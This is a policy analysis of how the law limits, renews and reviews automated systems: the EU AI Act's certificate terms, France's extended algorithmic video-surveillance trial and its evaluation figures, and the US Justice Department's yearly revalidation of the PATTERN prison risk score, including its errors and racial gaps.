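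The five-year limit remains in force for now. The Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, as Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports. National governments support simplification but want adjustments, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States support simplification of rules but are awaiting adjustments*.

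### The AI Act's expiring certificates

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, sets requirements for high-risk AI systems on matters such as data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Before selling such a system, its developer, called the provider, must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets these requirements. If a notified body does the assessment, Article 44 limits how long the certificate is valid.

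Certificates last at most five years for AI in products covered by listed EU safety laws, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. They last at most four years for AI used for sensitive purposes on a separate list, which includes biometrics, hiring and public benefits. A provider can ask for an extension of up to the same length, but the notified body has to reassess the system first. Small changes approved in between don't extend the term, because a supplement to a certificate expires with it.

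If a system stops meeting the requirements before its certificate expires, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by the body's deadline. The body must give reasons for its decision, and the provider must be able to appeal it.

On paper, Article 44 sets up periodic reauthorization, with the burden of proof on the provider. It doesn't extend a certificate while a late reassessment is completed, so a provider could lose its certificate because its notified body is slow. The article also doesn't require organisations that already use a system to switch it off when the certificate expires. Selling a new scanner is clearly different from using an old one, but the distinction is much less clear for software that a vendor supplies as a continuing online service.

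### Why expiry reaches so few systems

For most of the sensitive uses, nobody issues a certificate that could expire. Instead, the provider checks its own system, draws up the documents and declares that the system complies.

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it | Longest certificate |
|---|---|---|
| AI in listed products, such as medical devices | A notified body, where the product law requires one | Five years |
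| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied recognised technical standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | Four years, or none if the provider assesses itself |
| Other biometrics | A notified body or, for systems used by police, immigration and asylum authorities, a public supervisor | Four years |
| Infrastructure, education, hiring, benefits, credit, other policing and migration tools, courts | The provider | None |

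The last row includes most systems that decide matters such as jobs, benefits and liberty. Software that ranks job applicants or estimates whether a suspect will reoffend can therefore stay in use indefinitely without renewal. The number of biometric certificates may also fall once the overdue technical standards exist. A provider of face recognition has to use an outside assessor until then, but can assess itself afterwards if it follows the standards fully.

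Some systems fall outside the high-risk rules. A provider can conclude that a system on the list of sensitive uses poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but it must document that conclusion and register the system. The Act also covers only software that infers how to produce its outputs. Australia's aged-care algorithm, which the government describes as rule-based, might not count as AI under this definition even though it sets people's funding.

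Self-assessment is defensible because a notified body used to testing machines may know little about hiring, and mandatory certificates for every listed use would have created a long queue on the first day. Public supervisors can still investigate a self-assessed system and order its provider to correct or withdraw it, but they have to find the problem and start the case themselves.

If the whole device proposal passes, medical AI will have no fixed certificate term under either device law or the AI Act. In July 2026 lawmakers moved AI in machinery out of the Act's direct requirements and into machinery law, but kept medical devices under those requirements. The proposal would move medical devices out as well. BEUC objects that lawmakers had only just rejected that idea. If lawmakers drop the five-year limit for devices but leave them under the AI Act, they will need to clarify whether the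 Act's own limit applies to a device whose certificate under device law has no end date.

### When a change requires a new assessment

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", whether it assessed the system itself or used a notified body. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke).

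For example, a company sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. In its first assessment, the company plans to retrain the software every month and sets limits on how much its accuracy may change. Retraining within those limits does not require a new assessment. If the company later adds a feature that scores video interviews, it probably needs a new assessment, because the feature was not in the plan and could affect accuracy and fairness. A customer that makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must then usually share technical documents and known limitations, and provide access for testing.

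This is a practical way to handle software that changes constantly, but it depends on how broadly the provider writes its plan. The device proposal has a similar change plan, which the manufacturer and its notified body agree in advance. The Commission estimates that notified bodies now charge about €52,500 to review a change to a device's technical file, so manufacturers have good reason to want a broad plan, but a notified body can refuse one that is too broad. For hiring or benefits software, the provider writes the plan, decides whether an update fits it and carries out any new assessment, so nobody outside the company has to agree.

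Unlike a fixed renewal date, the modification rule does not trigger a new assessment when only the population has changed. For most listed uses, the Act relies instead on the provider's monitoring after sale and on the organisations that use the system.

### Updating a fundamental rights assessment

Some of those organisations must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. It covers the listed sensitive uses except critical infrastructure. The organisation must describe how it will use the system, how often and for how long, who is likely to be affected and how they could be harmed. It must also explain who will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including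 how people can complain. It must then send the results to the public supervisor.

The organisation must update this information if it considers that any part has changed or is out of date. Suppose a city tells the supervisor that it will use software to check 500 benefit claims a month, with a caseworker reading every file. Two years later it checks 5,000 a month, and caseworkers read one file in ten. The assessment is clearly out of date, and the city has to revise it. But the city itself has to notice the change, and it can keep using the software while it revises the assessment.

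Organisations do not have to update the assessment by a set date, although some assessment duties in North America do come with a schedule. The supervisor does not have to approve the assessment either. The duty is weaker than a scheduled reassessment because an organisation that sees no change never has to repeat the assessment.

The 2026 amendments let an organisation refer to its data protection assessment, or copy in parts of it, where the two assessments overlap. They also require the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, to develop a questionnaire, including an automated tool. These changes will save small agencies time, but a data protection assessment mainly covers how an organisation handles personal information and may include little about whether a caseworker can realistically overrule a score.

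### Shortages of assessors and the AI deadlines

The EU has already postponed the high-risk rules once, before they took effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The reasons were similar to those for devices. Technical standards were late, and countries had not set up supervisory authorities. A biometric certificate issued on 2 December 2027 for the full four years would expire in December 2031, so Article 44 is unlikely to be really tested before then.

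AI systems are unlikely to face a backlog as large as the one for devices, because far fewer of them need an outside certificate and the Act largely exempts those already on sale. A system that reaches the market before the new rules start can stay there without a new assessment until its provider significantly changes the design. The 2026 regulation clarifies that the exemption covers every later copy of the same type and model. If a vendor sells one copy of its hiring software in November 2027, it can sell the same design to a hundred more employers in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. The 2024 Act set a deadline of August 2030 for older systems intended for public authorities, but it set none for systems used by private employers and banks.

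This exemption avoids a queue by leaving the oldest systems unexamined. Like the device postponement, it also gives vendors a reason not to change their designs. For example, a vendor that finds its software ranks older applicants unfairly might have to redesign it, and the redesign could make the software subject to all the requirements the vendor had avoided.

Medical AI is the likeliest place for a shortage of assessors, because several deadlines fall close together.

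| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2027 | New certificates for the highest-risk older devices |
| 28 January 2028 | Applications from existing product assessors that want to be designated under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Start of the AI Act's rules for AI in products |
| 31 December 2028 | New certificates for most other older devices |

The 2026 regulation is meant to ease the shortage by letting notified bodies that already check products assess the AI in them before they have a separate designation. It also allows a single application for both roles. But the 51 bodies designated for medical devices by late 2025 would still have to learn to assess AI while clearing their existing backlog. They would also have to start renewing certificates from 2023 at the same time, unless lawmakers drop the five-year limit first. If many of them fall behind, hospitals and manufacturers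 will have the same argument for more time as in 2023.

Conditional certificates could reduce that pressure. The European Society of Cardiology wants notified bodies that issue them for devices to state exactly which evidence is still missing, such as a trial or an analysis of patient registries. An assessor could then give the weakest systems short certificates and the rest longer ones, so fewer reviews would come due at once.

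The Commission can also require outside assessment for hiring, benefits, policing and the other self-assessed uses, and it does not need a new act of Parliament to do so. Systems for those uses would then need certificates that expire. Article 43 first requires the Commission to consider how well self-assessment is working and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. As long as assessors are scarce, the Commission will have a legal reason not to require expiring certificates for those systems.

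## Algorithmic video surveillance in France and its moving end date

The AI Act sets no end date for most policing software, but France set one for software that analyses live camera footage. In May 2023, with the Paris Olympics a year away, Parliament allowed police and transport operators to try this software at large events until 31 March 2025. Permission would end unless Parliament voted to renew it, and an official committee had to report on the results beforehand. This is the closest case so far to a true sunset clause on an automated system. Permission lapsed in 2025, but Parliament later restored it and has now extended it to 2030.

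### What the software does and what the law allowed

The software analyses images from ordinary surveillance cameras. Before an event, technicians mark a zone in each camera's view, such as a railway track, and set a threshold, such as more than ten people at a density above five per square metre. When something in the zone crosses the threshold, an operator receives an alert with the camera, the time and the type of event. The alert does not show which part of the image triggered it, so the operator has to look at the footage and decide whether to send anyone. The suppliers trained the software beforehand, and it did not keep learning during the trial.

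A government decree listed eight events that the software could flag: abandoned objects, weapons, movement in the wrong direction, people or vehicles in forbidden areas, people on the ground after a fall, crowd surges, overcrowding and fires. The law banned facial recognition and other biometric identification. An alert could not by itself justify a prosecution or any decision about a person. *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the report of the official evaluation committee (Comité d'évaluation), describes these rules.

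Operators could use the software only to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events that were particularly exposed to terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. The prefect, who represents the state locally, had to authorise each use, and each authorisation could last at most one month. The Constitutional Council, which can review laws before they take effect, upheld these provisions on 17 May 2023, partly because they limited the kinds of event and the length of each authorisation. Under the law, a prefect "may" end an authorisation when the conditions for it no longer hold, but the Council ruled that the prefect must do so immediately.

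Several cities and transport operators had bought or tested similar software before 2023. According to the Sénat's summary of *Rapport d'information*, a review of the law by two senators (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025), the law gave a legal framework to practices of uncertain legality. The law also stopped some of those practices. The Paris metro operator, RATP, and the national railway, SNCF, cancelled tests planned for 2024 under a European project, partly because the project's software could search for people by their clothing.

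Opponents doubted from the start that the end date would hold. The Assemblée nationale's *Première séance du jeudi 23 mars 2023* (2023) records the deputy Ugo Bernalicis predicting that the government would make the trial permanent on the grounds that everyone in the field says it works. The interior minister, Gérald Darmanin, repeated the phrase back to him. The trial was then due to end on 31 December 2024, a date that moved by three months before the bill became law.

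### What the evaluation found

Parliament required an evaluation three months before the end date, and *Amendement no CL201* (Belluco, Regol and colleagues, 2023) added a duty to publish it online. The evaluation committee included legislators, independent experts on technology, data protection and civil liberties, and representatives of the police and transport operators that used the software. Between April and December 2024, operators used the software at 33 events, in about 70 places and on about 800 cameras. Almost all of them used a product from one company, Wintics, and only the city of Cannes tried a competitor, Videtics.

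The operators supplied these counts.

| Event | Operator and period | Alerts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person or vehicle in a forbidden area | RATP, Olympics | 1,546 | 324 (21%) |
| Person or vehicle in a forbidden area | SNCF, six events | 893 | 233 (26%) |
| Overcrowding | RATP, Olympics | 346 | 41 (12%) |
| Overcrowding | Paris police, Paralympics | 401 | 42 (10%) |
| Movement in the wrong direction | Paris police, Paralympics | 21 | 0 |
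| Crowd surge | Paris police, Paralympics | 2 | 0 |
| Abandoned object | RATP, Olympics | 193 | 151 (78%) |
| Abandoned object | SNCF, six events | 629 | 423 (67%) |
| Fire | Paris police, Paralympics | 7 | 3 (43%) |

The software did best at detecting people in forbidden areas or going the wrong way. Committee members saw a single step in the wrong direction set off an alert. Many errors came from perspective, because in a flat picture a passenger near the platform edge can appear to be over the tracks. At Vaires-sur-Marne, an Olympic site outside Paris, moving branches and insects also caused alerts.

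The results for overcrowding look good partly because operators set high thresholds to avoid false alarms. The software also sometimes had difficulty counting people in very dense crowds, where an accurate count matters most. The committee could not reach a firm view on crowd surges. RATP had set the required speed so high that it received no surge alerts during the Olympics.

Transport operators especially wanted to detect abandoned objects, since SNCF sets up a security cordon for about 14,000 of them a year. But the software mistook benches, puddles and seated people, including homeless people, for luggage. Of SNCF's 270 alerts during the Olympics, 102 were technically correct, but 81 of those were for cleaning equipment, leaving 21 that SNCF considered relevant.

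Only Cannes tested the detection of firearms. During the film festival in May 2024, the software raised alerts for outstretched arms and people scratching their noses, and missed some guns that police officers were carrying. By the Christmas market, with lower cameras and better settings, it detected soldiers' weapons and toy pistols, though it still produced many false alerts. The results for fires and falls were very poor. The software confused car lights and illuminated signs with fires, and in Cannes it mistook a pavement for a person on the ground. The Paris police gave up on detecting falls after early tests.

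Even correct alerts were rarely useful. RATP received 2,085 alerts during the Olympics, of which 1,569 were correct. Its staff passed 14 to the command post, or about one in 150 of all alerts. At the Cannes film festival, the software raised 37,194 alarms. Staff reviewed 25,639 of them, and none required sending an officer. SNCF recorded seven interventions up to the end of the Paralympics.

The Paris police reported that 55 of their alerts at the Paralympics had led the control room to act. The Comité d'évaluation credited the alerts with only one intervention in a risky situation that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, an intrusion at Vaires-sur-Marne. Both figures can be right, because a control room may act on an alert about something officers have already seen. But the first measure makes the case for renewal look much stronger.

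The Games were a poor test in one respect, because so many police, soldiers and volunteers were present that the software had few gaps to fill. The committee found it most useful in places with few patrols. Results also improved as staff learned to place cameras and adjust the settings, although the software barely changed. The small number of interventions may therefore understate how useful the software would be in an ordinary year.

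Operators rarely measured how many events the software missed, which is the more serious gap in the evidence. To measure this, someone has to watch the same footage or stage incidents, such as by leaving a bag on a platform. The committee asked for such checks several times, but only some operators carried them out, and only occasionally. Without them, nobody can say whether it would be safe to have fewer people watching the screens.

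The committee concluded that the software had limited but real operational value, and found no breach of constitutional or European law. It declined to say whether the trial should continue, which it called a political choice. It considered the trial too narrow to support a general judgement about such software, and it did not examine alternatives, such as other kinds of sensor.

### From March 2025 to 2030

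The campaign to extend the trial began before its results were available. In September 2024, the Paris police chief told deputies that he strongly favoured renewal and would push for it. On 18 March 2025, 13 days before the trial was due to end, the Assemblée nationale gave final approval to the *Proposition de loi relative au renforcement de la sûreté dans les transports* (2025), a transport security bill to which legislators had added an extension.

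The Constitutional Council struck out the extension on 24 April 2025. Article 45 of the Constitution requires an amendment to have at least an indirect link with the bill as first introduced. The Council found that the extension had none, according to a submission on another law by La Quadrature du Net (2025), a digital rights group that campaigns against the software. The rest of the bill became law four days later as *Loi no 2025-379 du 28 avril 2025* (Journal officiel, 2025).

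The ruling concerned procedure, so it did not settle whether the software was useful or intrusive. It left the end date in place, and an Assemblée nationale study of a bill on shop cameras confirms that the trial ended on 31 March 2025. Permission stopped at once, unlike under Section 702, where existing court orders outlasted the law. Parliament had voted so late that permission would have lapsed for about four weeks even if the Council had approved the extension.

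The gap lasted much longer than that. The government put a new extension into its bill on the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps, and the Assemblée nationale's report on the bill discusses the trial as part of security for those Games. Deputies were still working on the bill in the parliamentary session that began in October 2025, so the software had no legal basis for at least six months. The resulting law revived the trial until 2027, so it is set to end more than two years before the Games used to justify it.

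During the Assemblée nationale's committee debate, one supporter of the trial said that when it ended in 2028, Parliament would have to consider a new law in light of the results, or give up the technology if its usefulness had not been shown.

Parliament acted sooner. In spring 2026 the government proposed a security bill known as RIPOST, and the record of the Sénat's sitting on 20 May lists an article to prolong the trial and widen its scope. The Sénat's *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026), the bill as the Assembly amended it in July, shows that the government used an accelerated procedure, which shortens parliamentary debate. The Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance* (2026).

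La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) describes what Article 50 of the final law changed.

| | 2023 law | RIPOST law |
|---|---|---|
| End date | 31 March 2025 | 2030 |
| Where operators may use it | At exposed events, around them and on transport serving them | Also around buildings and public places that are particularly exposed, permanently or in exceptional circumstances |
| Length of each authorisation | Up to one month | Up to three months, renewable while the threat persists |

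A ministerial order will list the new sites. The change to authorisations matters more than it might seem from the extra two months. The reason for watching a football match ends with the match, but if the law treats a site as permanently exposed because of what it is, a prefect may never find that the threat has passed. Both changes also loosen limits that the Constitutional Council relied on when it upheld the first version.

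### A longer trial or a series of small steps

The government mainly argues that nobody can watch all the cameras. SNCF has about 70,000 and only a few dozen people to monitor them. Officials also wanted better tools after the disorder at the 2022 Champions League final near Paris, and hoped to support French suppliers.

The evaluation contains a better argument for the longer authorisations. Many events ended before staff had finished adjusting the settings. The Paris police also wanted to use the software in response to incidents. During the Olympics, a marten damaged fibre-optic cables near the Château de Vincennes three nights in a row. The police, who did not yet know the cause, considered setting the software to watch the spot, but the case did not strictly fit the law and the paperwork would have taken too long. A person eventually identified the animal by looking through the footage.

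La Quadrature du Net calls the extensions a "strategy of small steps" that gradually makes the software part of daily life and prevents a real debate about whether to have it at all. It notes that prefects have already accepted Taylor Swift concerts and the NRJ Music Awards as events at serious risk. France's human rights commission, the CNCDH (2024), called the trial a new stage in a surveillance network that already had an estimated 90,000 cameras. The data protection authority had already warned in 2019 against using experiments to accustom people to intrusive surveillance.

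Each law kept the word "experiment" while allowing more than the one before, and Bernalicis had predicted much of this. Other proposals have built on the trial. In an Assemblée nationale report, a deputy steering a bill on cameras in shops presented it as a continuation of what Parliament had done for the two Olympics. The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à généraliser la vidéoprotection algorithmique* (2026), which a senator introduced in May 2026, would make the software generally available.

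It is harder to show that anyone planned these steps in advance, and some of them failed. Legislators negotiating the final RIPOST text removed an amendment that would have legalised the software in shops. La Quadrature, which would have every reason to object, does not report that Article 50 lifts the ban on facial recognition. But the objection does not depend on a plan, because if each extension is a small change from the last, Parliament may never vote on the whole change from a one-month authorisation for a concert to a renewable one for a permanent site.

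### What the end date achieved

Because the trial had an end date, Parliament received evidence it probably would not have had otherwise, including figures that embarrassed some users of the software. The date also led to repeated votes and, in 2025, to an actual stop. It protected some data as well, because the original decree required operators to delete what they had collected by the end of the trial.

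It did much less to link renewal to results. Nobody had to prove the software was useful, and neither the law nor the committee specified how many false alerts or missed events would be too many. The list of eight events is in a decree, so Parliament could extend the trial without voting on whether to keep fire and fall detection, which had failed. A conditional renewal could have dropped those two functions and required operators to measure missed events.

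The RIPOST extension also weakened the end date because Parliament, by acting in 2026, cancelled the decision due in 2027, when France will hold a presidential election and more results might have been available. La Quadrature says it is unclear whether the evaluation committee will be reappointed. A law could forbid renewal until a new evaluation is published. That rule would bind an agency, but a later parliament could repeal it.

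Public opinion offers limited support for Article 50, which extends the software to other settings. A survey for the Comité d'évaluation found that most people broadly favoured the software but worried about safeguards, particularly if other users or settings were added.

### Dependence or political demand

Dependence on the software explains little of this history. Operators still had people watching their ordinary cameras every day, so they already had a fallback. Most ran the software on separate equipment, and payments to suppliers for the whole trial totalled less than €900,000 by early January 2025. The software played a very small part in the Olympics. Operators probably lost little when its legal basis lapsed for months in 2025.

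User demand explains much more. Almost all the RATP and SNCF staff whom the committee met wanted to keep the software, as did five of SNCF's six video operators in an internal survey. One Paris police officer was less enthusiastic, calling it "perhaps the future, not the present". RATP asked for permanent authorisations in certain areas and for use beyond cultural and sporting events, and Article 50 allows much of both. RATP's requests show that users wanted more than a continuation of the trial, though this does not prove that the requests shaped the law.

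The refusal in 2025 was therefore easy in practice, but Parliament still reversed it. The next refusal could be harder if stations use the software every day until 2030 and assign fewer people to watch their screens, because they will have lost part of the fallback that made the first lapse harmless.

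## The US federal prison risk score and its yearly revalidation

Each year, the US Justice Department must test a score that predicts reoffending among people in federal prison and publish the results. Congress imposed this requirement but set no end date for the score's use. The French Parliament, by contrast, set an end date for its camera software and required one evaluation before that date.

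The First Step Act, which became law in December 2018, requires a risk level for every federal prisoner and lets many of them earn time credits toward earlier release. It also requires a yearly review of the system that assigns the risk levels. Each review must include a statistical validation and check whether prisoners with the same risk level, but from different demographic groups, reoffend at different rates.

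### From a score to a release date

The score is called PATTERN, short for Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. It adds up points for as many as 15 factors, including age, criminal history, recent rule-breaking and completed programs. Separate versions for men and women each produce one score for general reoffending and another for violent reoffending. General reoffending means almost any new arrest or a return to federal prison within three years. Cutpoints turn each score into a minimum, low, medium or high risk level, and the Federal Bureau of Prisons uses the higher of the two.

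The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, includes a scoring guide in its *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), which can be applied to a hypothetical case. A 35-year-old man is in prison for fraud. He has behaved well there but has not finished any programs or the drug treatment he needs.

| Factor | General score | Violent score |
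|---|---|---|
| Age 30 to 40 | 21 | 12 |
| Criminal history of 7 to 9 points | 24 | 9 |
| Minor violence more than ten years ago | 1 | 2 |
| High school diploma | −2 | −2 |
| Total | 44 | 21 |
| Level | Medium (40 to 54) | Low (8 to 24) |

His overall risk level is medium. If he completes two of the programs that count, his general score falls by six points to 38, and he becomes low risk. Turning 41 would lower his score by seven points and also make him low risk.

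According to *Federal Prisons* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, an eligible prisoner earns 10 days of credit for every 30 days, or 15 days if he is at minimum or low risk and his risk has not risen over two consecutive assessments. Over 720 days, the man would earn 240 days at the lower rate and 360 at the higher one. His risk level makes a bigger difference to whether he can use the credits. At low risk, he can put them toward an earlier move to a halfway house, home confinement or supervised release, but at medium risk he has to petition the warden, who can refuse. A difference of six points could therefore determine whether he spends most of a year in prison.

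### Errors in the first version

The act gave the department 210 days to develop and release the system, and a partial government shutdown took up some of that time. Three researchers set the point values using records of people released from federal prison between 2009 and 2013, then tested those values on people released in 2014 and 2015. After public comment, the department removed two factors it believed widened racial disparities. Prison staff began using version 1.2 in January 2020.

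That August, the National Institute of Justice hired two outside consultants, Rhys Hester and Ryan Labrecque, to carry out the yearly review. The institute's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports that the published scoring tables had wrong points for three items and a wrong cutpoint for men. The data behind the points also contained mistakes. The developers had counted each day of work in the prison factories as a separate completed work program, treated people who took part in a program as if they had finished it, and used a person's age at release instead of at assessment.

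When the reviewers corrected the data and reran the model, 37 of 60 weights changed. They then used both versions to score everyone who was in custody on 28 November 2020. The correction moved 5,130 men, or 4.2 percent, across the line between low and medium risk. The errors had helped 2,337 of them by placing them below the line and hurt 2,793 by placing them above it.

The department postponed the statistical revalidation until it had a corrected tool. The bureau fixed its scoring sheets and reassessed 1,745 people, but it kept using the old weights until May 2022, about 16 months after the department disclosed the errors. The department noted that the effect on credits was limited because the pandemic had disrupted prison programs. If permission to use the score had been due to expire in that period, someone would have had to suspend the score or openly approve a version with known errors.

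The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reported that, for more than 20 percent of people in custody, the risk level staff calculated by hand differed from the one a computer calculated. These people's results would have been unreliable even if the statistical model had been perfect. The bureau had automated its reassessments by the time the report came out.

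### The rebuilt score and the new cutpoints

The same report introduced version 1.3, with new weights from the corrected data. The new version predicted reoffending about as well as the old one, but the reviewers found statistically significant differences between racial and ethnic groups in 28 of 48 tests. The department said version 1.3 would "neither exacerbate nor solve these racial bias issues", according to NCJA's *DOJ Tweaks Risk Assessment Tool to Help Minority Prisoners*.

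In April 2022 the Attorney General changed the cutpoints for general reoffending, raising the line between low and medium risk so that more people could use their credits. The change took effect on 7 May, according to the *PATTERN 1.3 Score Sheets* from NACDL, an association of criminal defense lawyers. The National Institute of Justice says the change reduced the tool's racial impact.

New cutpoints can change who gets credits without making the scores more accurate. If Black and white men with 44 points reoffend at different rates, they will still do so after the cutpoints change. The Attorney General also kept the old cutpoints for violent reoffending, which limited the benefit because the bureau uses the higher of a person's general and violent risk levels. In the 2024 report, 4.5 percent of men had a low enough general score but missed out on credits because of their violent score. The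 figure was 1.1 percent in an earlier sample, though the two samples cover different years.

### What the fourth report found

The department published its third report in March 2023 and its fourth in August 2024. For the fourth, the reviewers started with 42,717 people who left federal prison in fiscal year 2019, which ended that September. They dropped those without a suitable early assessment, leaving 40,293 people, 35,136 of them men. Nobody had used PATTERN on these people while they were in prison, so the reviewers reconstructed their scores from old records. They then checked who was arrested again or returned to federal prison within one, two and three years.

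They measured accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing would give .5, and perfect ranking would give 1. For people's last assessments before release, the AUC ranged from .745 to .776, so PATTERN puts such a pair in the right order about three times in four.

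Reoffending also rises sharply with risk level. Within three years of release, 9.6 percent of minimum-risk men had reoffended, compared with 31.4 percent at low risk, 58.9 percent at medium risk and 77.5 percent at high risk. Violence is much harder to predict because it is rarer. Of the men rated at medium or high risk of violent reoffending, 68 percent had no arrest for violence in those three years.

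The reviewers looked for racial bias by comparing people with the same score. The table shows how each group's three-year rate of general reoffending differed from that of white people of the same sex.

| Group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 6.6 points lower | 7.9 points lower |
| Hispanic | 4.3 points lower | 4.4 points lower |
| Asian | 9.3 points lower | 9.9 points lower |
| Native American | 12.5 points higher | 11.1 points higher |

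A lower rate means that the score overpredicts reoffending for that group relative to white people. The result for Asian women is not statistically significant because the sample included only 96 of them. The score for violent reoffending underpredicts for Black men relative to white men, since their rate was 4.9 points higher than that of white men with the same score. Applying a single correction to both scores for Black men would therefore fix one and worsen the other.

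The overprediction for Black men has grown. The reviewers found no significant gap among those released in 2014 and 2015, but a gap of about 2 points for 2016 releases, 3 for 2017 and 6.6 for 2019.

A gap of that size matters most near a cutpoint. At the same score, Black men's odds of general reoffending were about 29 percent lower than white men's. By the report's estimate, each extra point raises a man's odds by 5 or 6 percent, so a Black man with 44 points is very roughly as likely to reoffend as a white man with 37 or 38. The white man would be classed as low risk and could use his credits, but the Black man would have to ask the warden for permission.

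### Whether base rates or arrests explain the gap

Critics of risk scores often compare false positives between groups. Among men who did not reoffend, PATTERN had rated 41 percent of Black men and 19 percent of white men as medium or high risk. The National Institute of Justice replies that no tool can satisfy every definition of fairness when groups reoffend at different overall rates. In this sample, 50.0 percent of Black men and 43.2 percent of white men reoffended.

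For example, suppose a score works equally well for two groups of 100 people. In both groups, 70 percent of the people rated higher-risk reoffend, and 30 percent of those rated lower-risk do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk people | 60 | 30 |
| Higher-risk people who do not reoffend | 18 | 9 |
| Lower-risk people who do not reoffend | 28 | 49 |
| False positive rate | 18 of 46 (39%) | 9 of 58 (16%) |

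The false positive rates differ widely even though a given risk level means the same thing in both groups. A gap like the real one could therefore arise even if the predictions were unbiased.

The reply is correct, but it does not explain the more important finding that people at the same PATTERN level reoffend at different rates depending on their group, unlike in the invented example. Different base rates make it impossible to equalize every measure at once, but they do not prevent a score from meaning the same thing for everyone. The National Institute of Justice accepts this distinction. It describes the gap between groups at the same level as a form of racial bias and as its leading concern about the tool.

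PATTERN counts a new arrest as reoffending even if no conviction follows. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the data overstate how often Black people reoffend, and the true overprediction is larger than the reported one. Biased arrests after release therefore cannot explain the overprediction, but biased policing before prison could help to explain it, because people with longer criminal records get more points.

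Arrest patterns may also have changed since the developers set the points, using data on people who left prison between 2009 and 2013. If police later arrested fewer Black men relative to white men, those points would increasingly overpredict for Black men, which fits the growing gap. This explanation fits Black women less well, because the reviewers found overprediction for them even in the development data.

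The department hopes to use new convictions instead of arrests. In 2023 the bureau announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to collect the data. In January 2026 GAO reported that it was still too soon to tell whether this would work. Convictions might give a fairer measure, but they take longer to appear in the records, and prosecutors' decisions can be biased too.

### Whether prisoners can lower their scores

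Prisoners have challenged the score in court on different grounds, arguing that the points they cannot remove outweigh the points they can. The longest criminal history adds 40 points to a man's general score, enough on its own for medium risk. A diploma, residential drug treatment, two work programs and 11 other programs would together remove only 20. In *Charles Gatson v. Warden Carter* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland, a prisoner with those 40 points had earned credits but could not use them because he was rated high risk.

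The fourth report partly answers this objection. Of the men with at least two assessments, 30.5 percent moved to a lower level for general reoffending by their last one, and 3.0 percent moved to a higher level. Their scores fell by 7.5 points on average, about a third of which was due to aging. Men who moved down reoffended less often than those who stayed at the same level, though this does not prove that the programs changed their behavior. Averages are also a poor guide to what happens to someone who starts near the top of the scale.

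Frank Delorenzo, who was serving 112 months for conspiracy to commit robbery, was one of those people. His general score fell from 68 in April 2022 to 55 a year later, one point above medium risk. He calculated that he could never reach low risk before his release, so his 290 days of earned credit were of no use to him. In *Delorenzo v. Nunley* (Ballou, 2025), the judge rejected his challenge, ruling that the act promises prisoners a meaningful opportunity to lower their risk classification, but not their sentence. Delorenzo had less opportunity to lower his classification than his general score suggests, because his violent score of 40 was still nine points above the medium range.

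The judge also cited the March 2023 revalidation as "strong evidence of the validity and reliability" of PATTERN. Delorenzo's claims were not about race, so the judge did not need to weigh the report's findings on bias. Still, the case shows that a review with no pass mark can protect a system, because the government can cite the review's favorable results in court without having to act on the problems it finds.

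### How far the reports have fallen behind

| Published | Newest releases tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | None | Errors disclosed, validation postponed |
| December 2021 | Fiscal year 2017 | Version 1.3 and its group differences |
| March 2023 | Fiscal year 2018 | Similar accuracy, differences remain |
| August 2024 | Fiscal year 2019 | Similar accuracy, larger gaps for Black people |

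The intervals between reports grew from 11 months to 15 and then 17. The department published no PATTERN revalidation in 2025. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' web page *AG Reports on FSA* listed no newer report in January 2026, and apparently none has appeared since. The reviewers published a journal article, *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025), but it does not replace the department's yearly review.

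GAO nevertheless concluded in January 2026 that the department had validated PATTERN annually as the act requires. This conclusion is generous, since the latest report was already 17 months old. In September 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a new office to oversee the First Step Act. The office's listed duties include calculating time credits and monitoring compliance with the law, but not revalidating the score.

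The missing fifth report matters more than the earlier ones because it was due to cover people who left prison between October 2019 and September 2020, the first group to include people whom staff had scored with PATTERN before release. The three-year follow-up for that group ended in September 2023. The department has used PATTERN for almost seven years but has apparently never published a revalidation that includes people scored with it before release. The pandemic and changes in policing will make the results harder to interpret, as the National Institute of Justice warned, but the department should still publish them with a careful explanation.

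Some delay is unavoidable if reviewers wait three years to see who reoffends. They could publish an early check after one year, because the shorter follow-up gives similar results. For men's general reoffending, the AUC was .750 after one year and .775 after three.

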